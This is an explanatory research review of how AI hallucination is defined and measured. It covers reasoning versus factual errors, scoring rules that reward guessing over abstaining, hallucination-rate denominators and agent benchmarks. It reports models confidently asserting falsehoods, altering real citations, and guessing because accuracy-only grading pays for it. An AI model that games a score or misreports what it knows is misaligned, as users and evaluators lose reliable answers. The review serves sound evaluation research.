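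They call the first part data-driven and the second part reasoning-driven. Suppose a model answers x = 3 every time it sees 2x = 8. Each reply is the same as the average reply, so the reasoning-driven part is zero and the whole error counts as data-driven, even though the fault is plainly in the reasoning. A DeepSeek model once gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. The formula would count the variation between those replies as reasoning-driven, even though guessing a date takes no reasoning. The formula is useful for separating consistent errors from variable ones, but that is not the same as separating false facts from faulty reasoning steps.

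If nearly every wrong answer in maths is a reasoning error, and every reasoning error is a hallucination, then "hallucination" means roughly the same as "wrong answer", and a model's hallucination rate in maths is roughly 100% minus its accuracy. A definition could keep the two terms distinct by excluding unfinished solutions and admissions of failure, since neither misleads anyone. PRISM's formula gives no credit for either when the question has a fixed answer, so that part of the benchmark counts any failure to get the right answer as a hallucination.

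### Facts that models know but combine wrongly

Some wrong answers look like factual errors but may come from faulty reasoning. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists and one fact that rules one out. In their illustrative example, the model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the important modern physicist who did not come up with special relativity. The model may still answer Einstein because his name and relativity occur together so often in its training text.

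The models had no web search and saw only the two names and the description. Hu and colleagues also asked a separate question about the deciding fact for each scientist, to check whether the model knew it. The table gives the error rates and the share of errors that a model made despite answering both separate questions correctly.

| Model | Errors, less thinking | Errors, more thinking | Both facts known, less thinking | Both facts known, more thinking |
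|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 61% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 58% | 53% |

Guessing between two names would be wrong half the time, so 37.2% is a poor result. Gemini's rates may be low partly because an earlier step of the study used Gemini to write the questions. In every setting, at most 5.5% of the errors came with wrong answers to both separate questions, so complete ignorance of the deciding fact explains few of the errors.

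When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the worst produced errors on 3.4% of questions. The models could therefore compare two people when given the facts, but failed to recall the right fact when they needed it. By PRISM's definition this is a reasoning error, since the model has the facts but does not combine them. Someone who sees only the answer would call it a factual error, because the model has named the wrong scientist.

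Hu and colleagues suspected that common associations lead the models to wrong answers. A general preference for famous names does not explain the errors, because every model made fewer of them when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. They conclude that the errors come from particular associations, such as the one between a person and an award. This explanation remains a hypothesis because they could not check how often such associations occur in the training data.

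A second set of 500 questions tests models on everyday decisions and includes the relevant facts in each question. It was inspired by a case in which a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Gemini made 18 errors on the set, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182.

The advice to walk is hard to fit into any definition based on false statements, because 50 metres is a short walk and the reply need not misstate anything in the question. Hu and colleagues include it because they define hallucination by the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers and those an ideal reasoner would assign. That definition would also cover every other kind of wrong answer, including one from a model whose training data never mentioned Fermi.

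### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They usually learn first from worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and then from rewards for results such as a correct final answer (reinforcement learning). Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this training makes models hallucinate more.

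*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports much higher hallucination rates for reasoning models than for ordinary ones on three benchmarks, in comparisons such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) finds that this depends on how the models were trained. It compares 12 pairs of models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, all four models that went through both training stages, one of which is reinforcement learning, improved on both sets. All three that had only reinforcement learning got worse on TriviaQA, and most models with just one of the stages got worse overall.

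Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, see growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but they describe the effect of the full two-stage training as disputed. Yu and colleagues are more cautious. None of the 58 sources they examined established that one specified change, with everything else held constant, made a model better at reasoning and less reliable on facts. In most comparisons, the models also differed in their data, rewards or training method. This leaves the question open, since a lack of well-controlled comparisons isn't evidence against the effect.

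The PRISM experiment with Llama comes fairly close to isolating the effect of reasoning training on factual accuracy. It adds one kind of training to one model, which then gets better at maths and worse on facts. But it has no comparison model with the same amount of training on some other narrow subject, so it can't show whether learning to reason caused the decline or whether any narrow training would have done the same.

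In recent tests on the scientist questions, giving the same model more time to think cut errors by about three quarters for Claude and DeepSeek and slightly for GPT, but raised them slightly for Gemini. These questions require a model to combine facts, so they may favour longer thinking. The results don't show whether longer thinking helps a model recall a single obscure date.

The dispute is partly about what to count as a hallucination. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* uses the share of untruthful answers as its hallucination rate on one benchmark and the share of false judgments on another. Its researchers examined 200 errors from a question-answering test and traced most of them to incorrect reasoning steps. People who don't regard reasoning errors as hallucinations could agree that the models made more errors and still reject the title. After the maths training, the Llama model made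 fewer maths errors but many more errors of fact, so whether it hallucinated more or less depends on which errors are counted.

### The case for a separate name

The best reason to keep reasoning errors separate from hallucinations is that readers find and fix them differently. Anyone with the note and the working can see that the model should have divided by 240, without looking up a fact or searching for a source. The term "reasoning error" already describes the fault, and accuracy on maths and logic tests already measures it. Counting these errors separately is also practical. *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (2023) widens the usual definition of hallucination to include using facts that contradict the supplied text or lack support in it, but still records mistakes in the reasoning process separately.

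One argument for counting reasoning errors as hallucinations is that if a model wrongly states that "the clinic grew by 20%", the user receives a false statement whether the model misread a note or divided incorrectly. When the reply shows no working, a definition that counts only the misreading depends on something the user can't see.

This is a good argument for counting the false conclusion, but it doesn't require counting the false step. A checker can record "20%" as a false claim in either case, and add "reasoning error" as the cause when the working is visible. Concluding that Ana is a nurse would then be a reasoning error, but not a false claim if she is one.

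The argument for counting a faulty step as a hallucination is stronger when the user wants the reasoning and not just the answer. A student who asks for a proof may already know that the theorem is true. Lightman and colleagues note that models trained only on final answers regularly reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and such a proof would mislead the student even though its last line is true. "Therefore" means that one statement supports another. Using it when the support is missing is much like citing a real court case that does not support the point, which Magesh and colleagues count as a hallucination.

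## Confident wrong answers, abstention and knowledge the model fails to use

Under the strictest definitions, a reasoning error or an invented court case is a hallucination only if the model states it confidently. A reply of "I don't know" is not a hallucination, even if a test marks it as wrong.

Kim and colleagues take this view for two reasons. First, many definitions require a hallucination to sound plausible, but current models write so fluently that nearly all their output does, so the requirement no longer excludes much. Second, without a hedge, readers have no cue to check the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".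 All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know.

### What "confident" means

Kim and colleagues call a reply confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty, so a bare date counts as confident. This definition is easy to apply, but it doesn't test whether the confidence was misplaced. A model that is right 95% of the time when it states 95% confidence is not overconfident, yet the definition would count its remaining errors as hallucinations.

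Kim and colleagues are also inconsistent about weak confidence. They generally count hedged answers as expressed uncertainty, but a formal definition in their appendix includes only refusals and answers with a stated confidence of zero. Under that definition, an answer with a stated confidence of 10% counts as confident. This may not matter much in practice, because when they asked models for a confidence score with every answer, the models gave high scores to wrong answers and scores near zero almost only when declining to answer.

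A more serious objection is that a hedged error is still an error. If a hedge were enough to avoid a hallucination, a developer could eliminate all hallucinations without correcting any errors, by making the model start every reply with "I may be wrong, but". Readers would soon learn to ignore the warning. A hedge is useful only if the model adds it more often when it is more likely to be wrong.

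### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models encourages unwarranted confidence. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model maximizes its expected score by answering whenever p is above zero. For example, guessing a random date for Adam Kalai's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

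A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L.

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t can therefore set L = t/(1 − t). The average score then simplifies to

(p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. The table shows what happens to a model with a 60% chance of being right.

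| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | Abstain |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the version published in 2026.)

A tester can get the same effect by rewarding abstention instead. If "I don't know" earns 75% of a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers and stated the rule in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues want tests for models to state their scoring rules too, a format they call an "open rubric". A model that does well under several rules has shown that it can adjust how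 often it abstains.

This makes it harder to use misplaced confidence as a definition. An unhedged answer with a 60% chance of being right can be sensible or reckless, depending on the rule. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false weight limit for an elevator. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so no single level of confidence separates an acceptable mistake from a hallucination. A model that follows the rule perfectly will also make some confident mistakes. With a threshold of 0.9, it should answer every question on which it has a 95% chance of being right, and about one in 20 of those answers will be wrong.

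In a preprint, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, but an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

For example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so it would rank higher on an ordinary leaderboard.

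In an experiment with the same questions, each of four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave its original answer, and otherwise it abstained. Every model made fewer errors this way but gave fewer correct answers. A company that compared a model with and without this check by accuracy alone would choose the version without it, which hallucinates more.

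The grading argument shows which behaviour earns the most points, but not how many of a model's errors come from training towards such tests. It also assumes that a model can estimate its own chance of being right and act on the estimate. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a way to train models to answer or abstain according to a confidence threshold in the prompt, and notes that models trained with an earlier method for the same purpose did not change their behaviour when the threshold changed.

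Kalai and colleagues apply the word "hallucination" to miscounted letters as well as to bad guesses about obscure facts. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time, when the correct answer is 1. Saying "I don't know" would have avoided the error, but most users would expect a model to get such a simple count right.

In a summary of the research, Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But a model could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering every question with "I don't know", and nobody would want to use it.

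### How abstention changes the rate

A hallucination rate therefore depends on how evaluators count the questions a model declines. Suppose two models receive the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 900 right and 80 wrong and declines 20. Model B gets 500 right and 150 wrong and declines 350.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 8% | 15% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 8.2% | 23.1% |
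| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 80% | 30% |

Model A looks better on two of these measures and much worse on the other. Bang and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's rate of 45% using only the questions it attempted, so that figure is not comparable with rates that have a different denominator.

One measure is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Model A nearly always gives a wrong answer in these cases, while Model B usually declines. The measure is reasonable, but it can mislead someone choosing a model, because Model A has more right answers and fewer wrong ones overall. Model A therefore scores higher than Model B under any penalty for errors.

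A model's rate can also get worse as the model improves. If Model A learned the answers to the 20 questions it used to decline, it would have 920 right answers and still have 80 wrong ones, but its rate would rise from 80% to 100% because it would have no abstentions left. The rates of the two models are also based on different questions. Model A's comes from the 100 questions it couldn't answer, which are probably very hard, while Model B's comes from 500 questions that include many easier ones.

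Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that reports this measure. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, and their test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version from October 2026, calculates the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

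The company gave these rates for four leading models in the fall of 2026. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The figure for Astra comes from the company's November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and those for Opus and Carbon come from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The effort setting may matter a good deal, since Carbon's rate is only 4% at medium effort.

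These hallucination rates are shares of the questions a model did not get right, not of all the questions. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Those errors make up about 57% of the 21% it did not get right, so its hallucination rate is close to Astra's even though it has the best overall result.

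A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much either. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the test was 1%, which Artificial Analysis recorded for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that small can get such a rate by declining to answer almost all the questions it doesn't know the answer to, however many there are.

Some drops in the rate reflect real improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, without a loss of accuracy. The higher rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, 59%, may not be comparable with the 51%, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

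OpenAI's own rate for GPT-6 Astra was far lower. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the company first listed it as 4.2% on its launch page, then changed it to 2%, and also lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. A gap between 2% and 51% for the same model is too large to be a measurement error, so the two companies must have used different questions, settings or counting rules.

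Even people who follow the field closely misread the denominator of the hallucination rate. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) defined the rate as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers and abstentions. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* instead defined it as wrong answers divided by total answers. It then gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which is impossible under that definition because the two add up to 142%. By the company's definition, the model got 88% of the remaining 46% wrong, or about 40% of all questions. Claude Opus 4.5, with an accuracy of 43% and a rate of 58%, got about 33% of all questions wrong.

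### Asking again in other words

A confident wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the fact, or that it has the fact but didn't produce it this time. Kim and colleagues try to distinguish the two by asking the question again in different ways.

They gave each question up to 30 paraphrases. They combined these with three instructions that ask for nothing but an answer, and with five settings for how the system picks tokens. This makes 450 versions of a question, none of which adds a hint. They also checked that the paraphrases did not, on average, make the right answer more probable. If the model fails to answer the original question correctly, its error gets one of three labels:

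- **Semantic illusion:** the model gives the right answer to at least one version.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** it never gives the right answer, but it says that it is unsure at least once.
- **Confabulation:** it gives a confident wrong answer every time.

Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but they don't count expressed uncertainty. "Semantic illusion" is a term from psychology. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is the clinical word for false accounts that fill gaps in memory.

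They tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, without web search. They then repeated the labelling with an added instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table gives the share of errors with each label when they used ten paraphrases.

| Label | Answer-only instructions | "I don't know" instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
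| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

So in most cases where a model had seemed certain of something it didn't know, it would admit uncertainty if the prompt allowed it to. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that many confident errors are guesses a model could have withheld. But the fall from 36% to 4% came from relabelling the models' replies to the original questions, not from better answers.

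#### Where the labels go wrong

Four invented sets of replies about Kalai's birthday show how the rules work.

| Reply to the original question | Replies to the other versions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong date | Always a wrong date | Confabulation |
| A wrong date | One right date, otherwise wrong dates | Semantic illusion |
| A wrong date | One "I don't know", otherwise wrong dates | Expressed uncertainty |
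| "I don't know" | One right date, otherwise "I don't know" | Semantic illusion |

In the row labelled "Expressed uncertainty", the user gets a flat, false date, which fits Kim and colleagues' definition of a hallucination. Yet it isn't counted as one, because the model hedged once in reply to a question the user never asked. In the last row, the user gets an honest "I don't know", but the written rule makes it a hallucination because the model gave the right date for another version of the question. Both problems arise because the definition is about a single reply, while the labels depend on all the replies to a question. Recording separately whether the original reply was confident and whether the model ever got the answer right would avoid them.

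A single right answer may also be luck. If a model picked a random birthday for each of 450 versions of a question, at least one would be right about 71% of the time. Real models are less random because they tend to repeat themselves, and Kim and colleagues recommend only about ten paraphrases for ordinary use. Ten random birthdays would include the right one less than 3% of the time. But if a question has only two plausible answers, ten coin tosses would almost certainly produce the right one, and the error would count as a semantic illusion whether or not the model knew the answer.

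The results suggest that luck of this kind does not explain most of the illusions. In half of its illusions, Gemma answered at least 17% of the paraphrases correctly (about five out of 30), and Llama at least 13% (about four). That is far better than guessing a date at random, but it is about what a model would achieve by guessing among six to eight likely candidates, so some illusions may reflect a rough idea of the answer more than a stored fact.

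Kim and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Adding more paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to illusion but never the reverse, so they treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit on what the model can't retrieve. They also found that the labels are fairly stable. Labels based on ten paraphrases agreed with those based on all 30 at about 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Llama gave identically worded replies under different token settings only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time.

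#### Testing 14 methods

Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations and compared the results for each label. They gave the methods only the original questions. Some methods check whether several answers to the same question disagree, some use signals from inside the network, and others bring in outside information.

The seven methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations they flagged, or 2% when the labels included the "I don't know" instruction. Three methods that use outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. The higher rate fits the idea that a model needs new information to fix a confabulation, although 20% is low if missing information is the whole problem. Kim and colleagues suggest that these methods often don't supply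 the particular fact that is missing.

The definitions of the two categories may explain part of the gap between 30% and 4%. A confabulation is a question that the model got wrong every time, so asking it again will probably fail, whereas an illusion is a question that it sometimes gets right. For a typical illusion, trying another paraphrase would work 13% to 17% of the time, which could account for a large part of the 30%.

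Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrases, so it does not follow from the definition alone. This fairly answers the charge of circularity, but the same gap would appear if the labels only sorted questions from easier to harder, with no sharp boundary between two kinds of error. The share of right answers to an illusion can be anywhere above zero, so the label covers both a model that succeeds once in 30 tries and one that succeeds 25 times, although the first is closer to a model that never succeeds.

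The detection results give stronger support for counting expressed uncertainty separately. Each uncertainty-based method scores how likely an error is to be a hallucination. With the answer-only instructions, the average score was highest for expressed uncertainty (0.61), which Kim and colleagues don't regard as hallucination, followed by confabulations (0.54) and illusions (0.43). When the prompt included the "I don't know" instruction, the methods missed 50% of the few remaining confabulations, compared with 36% of illusions. These remaining cases are the most worrying because the models kept asserting a false answer even when invited to admit uncertainty.

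Results varied widely between methods around these averages. The 50% figure had a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, so some methods missed very few confabulations and others missed most of them. Methods that read signals inside the network found confabulations better than methods that relied on the model's own words, but some of these groups contain only two methods. The researchers tested only short factual questions on two models, both much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

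### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues had already used "confabulation" differently in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). According to Niimi's summary in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026), they use it to mean an arbitrary answer that changes when the model answers the same prompt several times. Yarin Gal co-wrote both the Farquhar paper and the one by Kim and colleagues.

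Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. It treats "15 June" and "the fifteenth of June" as the same answer, because they mean the same thing. If a model gives three different dates in three tries, entropy is high, and if it gives the same date each time, entropy is zero. The two definitions agree on some cases but not on others:

| Repeated answers about a birthday | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
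|---|---|---|
| Different dates, all wrong | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong date every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Different dates, one of them right | The wrong ones are confabulations | Semantic illusion |

(The table assumes that the model never says it is unsure, and that rewording the question makes no difference to the pattern.)

DeepSeek's three dates for Kalai's birthday fit both definitions, as long as no other wording of the question would have produced the right date. A popular misconception that a model repeats every time fits only Kim and colleagues' definition. Semantic entropy can't detect such an error, because the answers don't vary. Readers can easily confuse the two senses of "confabulation". A claim that a method "detects confabulations" may mean it finds unstable answers, and the method may be useless against stable false ones.

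Neither definition shows why a model went wrong. A model may repeat the same false answer because it learned a falsehood, or because it learned the truth but a stronger association overrides it each time. It may also give varying answers because it learned nothing about the subject, or because it learned the right answer only weakly.

### Wrong answers despite the right knowledge

Models sometimes make errors even though they have the right answer. Hu and colleagues found many in their questions about scientists, where models knew both deciding facts but named the wrong person. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a related finding by Simhi and colleagues (2025), who documented errors that models made with high certainty even though they demonstrably had the correct knowledge. These errors are called CHOKE, short for "certain hallucinations overriding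 known evidence". They are a problem for methods that look for signs of uncertainty. They also make abstention an incomplete solution, since a model that is sure of a wrong answer is unlikely to abstain.

Yeom and colleagues examined such errors by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that could start the right answer, since an answer can often begin in several ways. In one example, the right answer was St. Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "C" 0.13 and "St" 0.12, and some rarer forms brought the total to about 0.50. "Mos", which begins "Moscow", had 0.31, more than any other single token. A system that always picks the most probable token would therefore start its answer with "Mos", even though the right answer had a higher total probability.

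One study calls an error a "commitment failure" if the tokens that could start the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. It tested nine instruction-trained models from the Qwen and Llama families on 3,000 short questions each. The share of errors that were commitment failures rose with model size in both families, from 16% for the smallest models to 47% for Llama 3.1 70B.

The 47% is only weak evidence that the largest model knew the answer in almost half the cases it got wrong. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model picked a token that could start the right answer and then continued wrongly. For instance, it might write Adam Levine when the right answer is Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is little evidence that the model knew the answer was Smith. Of Llama 70B's 1,659 errors, 780 were commitment failures. The model started with a token that did not fit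 the right answer in only 170 of these, about 10% of all its errors.

Those 170 are better evidence but not proof. "St" and "C" can begin many names besides St. Basil's Cathedral, so some of the 0.50 in the example may have belonged to other answers. A combined probability of 0.2 is also a low standard for knowledge, because it leaves up to 0.8 for wrong answers.

The study's result on confidence is clearer. Among the errors that started with the wrong token, the average probability of that token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen family and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama family. In versions of the same models without instruction training, it stayed at about 0.30. Instruction training therefore seems to make larger models assign a higher probability to a wrong first token. Even 0.57 is only moderate confidence, though, and users can't see it, because a short answer looks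 the same whether its first token had a probability of 0.3 or 0.9.

This kind of confidence differs from the kind Kim and colleagues use, which depends only on the words of the reply. Yeom and colleagues' definition of hallucination requires neither kind. They call a short answer hallucinated if it doesn't contain an accepted form of the right answer, so "I don't know" would count as a hallucination.

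In an experiment by Niimi, models apparently had the right information and changed it. Niimi asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. The request was hard to meet because most of the important work on these topics appears at conferences. The prompt also required the models to fill in every field, so they had no way to indicate that they couldn't name ten such articles.

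With reasoning off or minimal, the models mostly broke the restriction. About 75% of GPT-5.2's references and 66% of Gemini's were to real conference papers or preprints, usually with accurate details. With more reasoning, these shares fell to 13% and 26%. But 11% to 13% of the references now described a real paper with altered details, such as a conference paper presented as a journal article. Another 11% to 12% were to papers that did not exist.

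The altered references look like errors made despite knowledge, since the same models could often describe such papers correctly when they reasoned less. But Niimi did not look inside the models, so the experiment can't show that they had the right details available each time they gave false ones. It is also hard to blame misplaced confidence alone, because the prompt left the models no acceptable way to abstain. A user who wanted journal articles would notice a conference paper in the list at once, but would have to look up an altered reference to find out that the named journal never published the paper.

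## One general definition, tested on agents

An altered journal name in a reference, a misread patient count and a guessed birthday have different causes, but each is a claim that proves false when checked against the right source. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) build a general definition on this shared feature. They released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. (A different Liu led the study of legal citations.) They argue that existing definitions share a structure but differ in what counts as true, which researchers often leave unstated.

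### Four things to specify

Under this definition, a tester has to specify four things before judging a reply:

- The reference world, W, determines what is true. It consists of possible states of the world, possible histories (instructions, conversations, logs) and rules for which combinations can occur.
- The view, V, is the part of that world the model can observe.
- The conflict policy, P, settles which source to follow when two disagree.
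- The truth function, T, takes a claim and returns "true", "false" or "unknown", given W and P.

The tester then breaks the reply y to an input x into its observable claims, C(y). The reply contains a hallucination if

there is a claim c in C(y) for which T(x, c) = false.

One false claim is enough, however many true ones surround it.

In the main example, an article reports that a company called TechCorp had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts had expected. The chief executive, Jane Smith, blames the shortfall on supply problems in Southeast Asia. A model's summary gives the right revenue but adds that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that Smith praised its strong performance. The reference world is the article, the model has access to all of it, and no outside knowledge overrides it. Liu and colleagues mark the revenue claim as true and the other two as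 false.

The claim that Smith praised the company counts as a hallucination only because their reference world includes the rule that the article describes the events completely. Under that rule, anything the article leaves out is false, so every addition is a hallucination, as in the older research on summarization. Without the rule, the claim would be unknown, because the article doesn't say that Smith withheld praise, and an executive could blame suppliers and praise the company in the same interview.

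To see how the other choices matter, suppose that TechCorp corrects its revenue to $2.4 billion a week later and the user supplies both the article and the correction.

| Reference and policy | Revenue was $2.1 billion | TechCorp exceeded expectations | Smith praised the performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article, treated as complete | True | False | False |
| The article, not treated as complete | True | False | Unknown |
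| Both documents, not treated as complete; the correction overrides the article | False | True | Unknown |

The summary contains a hallucination in every row, but the claim about expectations is false in the first two rows and true in the last.

Changing the reference produces other existing definitions. If the reference is the facts of the world, a hallucination is a false statement, which is how most news reports about chatbots use the word. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The user supplied no document, so the view is empty, but the claim is still false. If the reference is the training data, the definition is close to Bang and colleagues'. The answer in the Sherlock Holmes case, from the same paper, depends on whether the policy gives priority to the passage or the real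 world.

### False beliefs, poor plans and ignored goals

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Much of its output is actions, such as mouse clicks, which are neither true nor false. Liu and colleagues therefore look at the assumptions behind an action.

In their example, a user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a button called "submit-btn" and writes that it is clicking Submit to complete the payment. This is a hallucination because the agent tried to click, and described clicking, a button that the page's code does not contain.

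They separate this from two failures in which the agent reads the page correctly. Clicking "Confirm Payment" before entering the card number is a planning error, and ignoring the form to browse the shop is a failure to follow instructions. Their definition is narrower than Huang and colleagues' scheme, in which an ignored instruction is also a hallucination.

The click alone doesn't always show which kind of failure occurred. If an agent presses "Cancel", it may have abandoned the goal, or it may have misread the label and thought the button would make the payment. Only the misreading would be a hallucination. A tester may be able to tell the two apart from the agent's written reasoning, but not from a log of clicks alone.

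### MIRAGE-Bench

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, had already proposed a wider definition for agents. They count an action as a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, to the history of the agent's actions and their results, or to what the agent currently observes. Like Liu and colleagues, they don't count every wrong action. For example, an agent that clicks a random button because it doesn't know the software is wrong but has not hallucinated.

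Agents rarely take the same path twice, which makes their errors hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran agents in six existing test environments, including simulated offices and websites, and looked for moments when a hallucination was likely. They saved all the information available to the agent at each of these moments and gave this snapshot to each model, which had to choose the next action. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote variations on the snapshots and judged the actions as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated.

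In one snapshot, an agent has to message several colleagues about their invalid passwords. It has finished with Mike Chen and tries to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and Mike's conversation stays on the screen. The agent then sends Mark's message to Mike. This fits both definitions, because the agent acts on the false belief that Mark's conversation is open.

Hallucination rates for the 13 models ranged from 26% for DeepSeek's reasoning model, which could not process all the snapshots, to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o's rate was 34%. Rates varied more by situation than by model. When the user's goal was impossible, they were between 35% and 65%, but pop-up advertisements led to hallucinations in at most 15% of cases. The researchers chose moments that tend to cause trouble, so these rates don't measure how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. Small differences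 between models are also unreliable, because o4-mini agreed with human judges on only about 76% of a sample of 160 actions.

The two definitions classify another snapshot differently. An agent asks a colleague for a list of people at a meeting, and the colleague asks which department organized it. The agent's context doesn't contain the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user, while DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was the engineering department. MIRAGE-Bench counts the invented answer as a hallucination. But if the reference world is what the snapshot contains, Liu and colleagues' truth function returns "unknown", so the answer is not a hallucination.

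### HalluWorld

Seven of the researchers behind the general definition also built a benchmark on it. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses settings where software can track the whole reference world, so the facts aren't in dispute. The benchmark has 839 questions about gridworlds (small maps with rooms, doors, fires and floods), 350 about chess positions and 529 about records of an agent working at a Linux command line. Some questions only require reading what is visible, while others require remembering earlier states, predicting what an action will cause, or recognizing that the evidence is insufficient to answer.

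The table gives the share of wrong answers, in percent, for five of the models.

| Model | Gridworlds | Chess | Command line, all questions | Command line, uncertainty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with thinking | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 23.1 |
| o3 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking | 6.4 | 24.7 | 15.7 | 39.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3 | 44.5 | 56.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.6 | 62.9 | 38.4 | 47.1 |

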